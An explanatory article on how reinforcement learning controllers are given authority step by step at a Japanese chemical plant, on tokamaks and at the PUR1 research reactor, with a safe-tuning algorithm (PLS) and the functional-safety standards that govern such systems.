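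ENEOS Materials used a more informative variant at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation column had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The company wanted a reinforcement learning algorithm from Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, to take over.

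The most detailed account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa sponsored the article, so its figures deserve some caution. According to Sakura, engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the policy in it and checked its control actions. They returned to training whenever the policy's energy benefit was unclear or they could not explain its behaviour.

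For the next six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, so the policy affected the column only through choices a person had approved. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months allows about 17,500 decisions. The share that operators rejected would be the best evidence from this stage, but Control Global does not report it. The accepted decisions also cannot show how the policy would have behaved without an operator to stop the bad ones.

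### Limited authority and a fallback that can recover

Once the policy sends commands to the equipment, engineers can limit how far it moves each control, how long it controls the equipment, or the conditions under which it may act. The right limits depend as much on the fallback as on the policy.

The earlier car, braking at 5 m/s², needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the fallback controller brakes at only 3 m/s² and so needs 67 m. If the policy fails 50 m from the wall at that speed, a perfect policy could still have stopped the car, but under the fallback it will hit the wall at 10 m/s. The switch therefore has to happen while the fallback can still stop the car, and the policy must never take the car past that point.

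Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) increased a policy's authority in small steps on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They trained the policy in simulation to hold the plasma's shape and position. It replaces the usual shape controller, reading magnetic sensors and commanding 18 coils 4,000 times a second. The control system can switch to the policy partway through a *discharge*, one run of the machine, so they first tried it near the end of discharges, where it would not disturb other experiments.

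In the first test, a separate, faster controller kept stabilising the plasma's vertical position. In the next, the researchers let the policy control the plasma for 3 seconds instead of 0.5, and then switched off the vertical stabiliser. Control quality stayed the same afterwards, but the plasma's outer edge had moved much closer to the wall of the machine. The heating was stronger than in the training example, and the policy was producing 15 per cent less total coil current. The plasma's centre was still on target, so an engineer who watched only that measurement would have missed the change at the edge.

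Subbotin and colleagues then changed how they varied plasma pressure in training. Over 11 discharges, one of the new policies usually kept its average shape error below 1.2 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly shifted the plasma. The error in the height of the X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself, was still about 4 cm. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to differences between the simulator and the real plasma.

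Learned policies have also controlled other tokamaks for similarly short periods. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists magnetic control on five machines, including EAST and HL-3 in China. On EXL-50U, another Chinese machine, a policy took over vertical control during set periods in more than ten discharges and stayed stable each time (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). A newer DIII-D policy followed moving shape targets in the two discharges described in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026). Ten discharges without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, and two with a rate of up to 78 per cent. These tests show that policies can transfer from a simulator to a real plasma, which was far from obvious, but they are too few to show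 that the policies are reliable.

### Limits outside the policy

Some limits on DIII-D hold whether or not the policy has learned them. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes software that several learned controllers share. One of these controllers is a reinforcement learning policy that sets the power of two groups of particle beams and of a microwave heater. It aims for a target plasma pressure and for a layer in the plasma that slows heat loss.

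The shared software checks the sensors before the policy runs and forces each command into a fixed range afterwards. Lower-level programs then turn the command into settings for individual beams and apply their own limits. If an essential sensor reports an error, the controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the software sends neither and informs the operators.

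Sending no command is simple to program but not always safe. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a future version could start a planned shutdown of the plasma instead. The case for an active fallback is just as strong for a falling drone or a patient whose glucose is dropping rapidly.

The PUR1 research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana shows a limit built into the hardware. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which the team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho with an automatic control loop, then used a reinforcement learning model to make the loop more autonomous. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power by moving an auxiliary rod, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod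 by hand.

This auxiliary rod is probably the one in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), which describes the same facility. That rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container. It belongs to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, and moving the rod changes the reactor's power only slightly. The reactor's three ordinary control rods stay under its own control system. A one-way link lets data leave that system but blocks incoming commands, so the learned controller can send commands only to the test rig.

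With this arrangement, even the neural network's worst possible command has only a small effect. The safety argument depends on the size of the rod's effect and on the one-way link, both of which engineers can measure or inspect. Because the argument does not depend on what the network computes, the demonstration is weak evidence about whether a learned policy could safely run a reactor. Idaho National Laboratory says that the reactor's own safety controls took priority throughout.

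### Adjusting a policy cautiously in live use

Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), which Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, turns the gradual increase of authority into an algorithm. It starts with a constrained decision transformer, whose actual reward and cost often differ from the targets that the operator sets. A policy with a target cost of 20 may really cost 45 per episode, or it may be so cautious that it costs 2. PLS leaves the network unchanged and searches for better targets in live use:

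1. The operator supplies one pair of targets that is already known to be safe, for example a low reward with a low cost.
2. The policy runs for a few episodes with those targets, and the operator records the actual reward and cost.
3. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that fits a smooth curve through data, predicts the results of nearby pairs. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is larger for pairs further from those already tested.
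4. The algorithm permits a new pair only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is within the limit.
5. Among the permitted pairs, it first tests those that could reveal more safe pairs. Once the remaining uncertainty is small, it looks for the highest reward.

The upper estimate is the predicted cost plus α standard deviations. For the j-th test, with |Z| candidate pairs and an allowed failure probability Δ:

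α = √(2 ln(|Z| j² π² / (6Δ)))

Here π is the number 3.14. With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, α is 4.0 for the first test and 5.6 for the fiftieth. Suppose the limit is 20 and the predicted cost of a pair is 15. On the first test, a standard deviation of 1 gives an upper estimate of 19, which is within the limit. A standard deviation of 1.5 gives 21, which exceeds it, so the algorithm has to learn more from safer pairs first.

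Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the expected cost stays within the limit for every pair that the algorithm tries. The guarantee therefore covers the tuning as well as the final policy. But it limits only the expected cost, so the policy from the earlier comparison, which causes one disaster in 1,000 episodes, could still pass.

The proof assumes that the operator knows a safe starting pair, that the measurement errors follow a bell curve, and that the expected cost does not change too abruptly between neighbouring pairs. Wachi and colleagues justify the Gaussian process with a second theorem, which links target and actual results. That theorem requires nearly deterministic dynamics and recorded data that cover the chosen targets, and it becomes accurate only as the number of recorded episodes grows.

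In tests on nine simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and five runs per task, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost met the limit on every task. The fairest comparison is with the unadjusted transformer, which had the same network design and settings but used the cost limit as its target cost. It broke the limit on two tasks. On the worse of the two, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, PLS reduced the normalised cost from 2.23 to 0.77, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. On the hopping robot, where the unadjusted policy was too cautious, PLS raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83.

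Searching over two numbers takes far fewer live episodes than retraining a network with thousands of weights. Wachi and colleagues admit that a few unsafe deployments may still occur, because the guarantee is probabilistic and the Gaussian process can't always be made accurate.

The method suits costs that appear in most episodes and vary gradually, such as minutes above a temperature limit. It works poorly for rare accidents, because a few live episodes with a new pair of targets will usually include none, and the model will treat the pair as safe. To handle rare accidents, the engineer would need to base the cost on near misses or add a shield.

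### Full authority at a chemical plant and a tokamak

At Yokkaichi, the policy eventually took direct control of the two valves. In a joint statement with the plant's owner, Yokogawa (2022) reported that the algorithm ran the process for 35 consecutive days. Control Global reports that there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product during that time. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa (2023) announced the algorithm's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing on the column.

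Sakura said that the policy coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Other changes at the plant since operators did the job could account for part of that saving. By 2026, the policy had been in use for more than four years without problems attributed to the model.

If each hour counts as a separate trial, 840 hours without a failure give a rough 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of one every 280 hours, or every 12 days. Four years without a failure, about 35,000 hours, lower the bound to one every 16 months. That is a good record for a controller whose mistakes normally waste steam, but it would be inadequate for the only barrier against an explosion.

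At Yokkaichi, ENEOS gave the policy "full authority" over two valves, within fixed limits written as rules. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control. In Sakura's summary, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS also kept conventional controllers wherever they already worked well.

The first policy to control the magnets of a real tokamak had much broader authority. On TCV, a research machine in Switzerland, it commanded all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It created several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the same vessel. In each discharge, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset moment, when the learned policy took over.

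The policy's developers had trained it to respect limits on quantities such as coil current by ending the simulation with a large penalty whenever it crossed one. Because the policy itself has to keep to these limits, that protection can fail when the policy does. The developers do not claim that it always avoids *disruptions*, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and can damage the machine. For any tokamak that cannot withstand a disruption, they advise adding an interlock or a simpler fallback controller. A power plant would presumably need one of these, while some failed discharges are acceptable on a research machine.

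### What functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the engineering of automatic protection, such as an interlock that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, grades each protective function by a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A function that works continuously must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level 4.

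Showing level 1 from operating experience alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours by the 3/n rule, or 34 years on one machine. The Yokkaichi record is about a ninth of that. Level 4 would take one machine 34,000 years. The standard therefore relies mainly on controlling the design process through traceable requirements, reviews and tests. These methods are poorly suited to a neural network because no engineer wrote a requirement for each of its weights. The software part of the 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above.

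IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for the process industries, separates ordinary control from protection. A plant must assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, unless the controller was developed to the standard. A learned policy on the control side can therefore be fairly unreliable without invalidating the safety case, provided that the interlocks are independent and can handle every failure it might cause. The Yokkaichi design follows this pattern. Idaho National Laboratory similarly says that its approach for PUR1 fits the US nuclear regulator's requirements because it works alongside the reactor's safety controls and does not replace them.

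Guidance written specifically for AI is more recent. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies systems by how much the AI can affect a safety function and whether existing methods are enough to show that the AI is acceptable. A valve controller outside the safety function can still affect it indirectly, for example by triggering the interlock more often than the designers expected. The report does not set requirements, but ISO and IEC began work on a successor that does, TS 22440, so a project team should check which documents are in force before settling its design. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, calls for a structured safety argument that covers the training data and continues with monitoring after release.

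IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety-related system, but a reinforcement learning policy that keeps learning after release modifies itself continually. A frozen network is much easier to assess. If operators need to adjust it, as in PLS, engineers can analyse the permitted range of the two targets in advance and treat any retraining as a new release, starting again in simulation.
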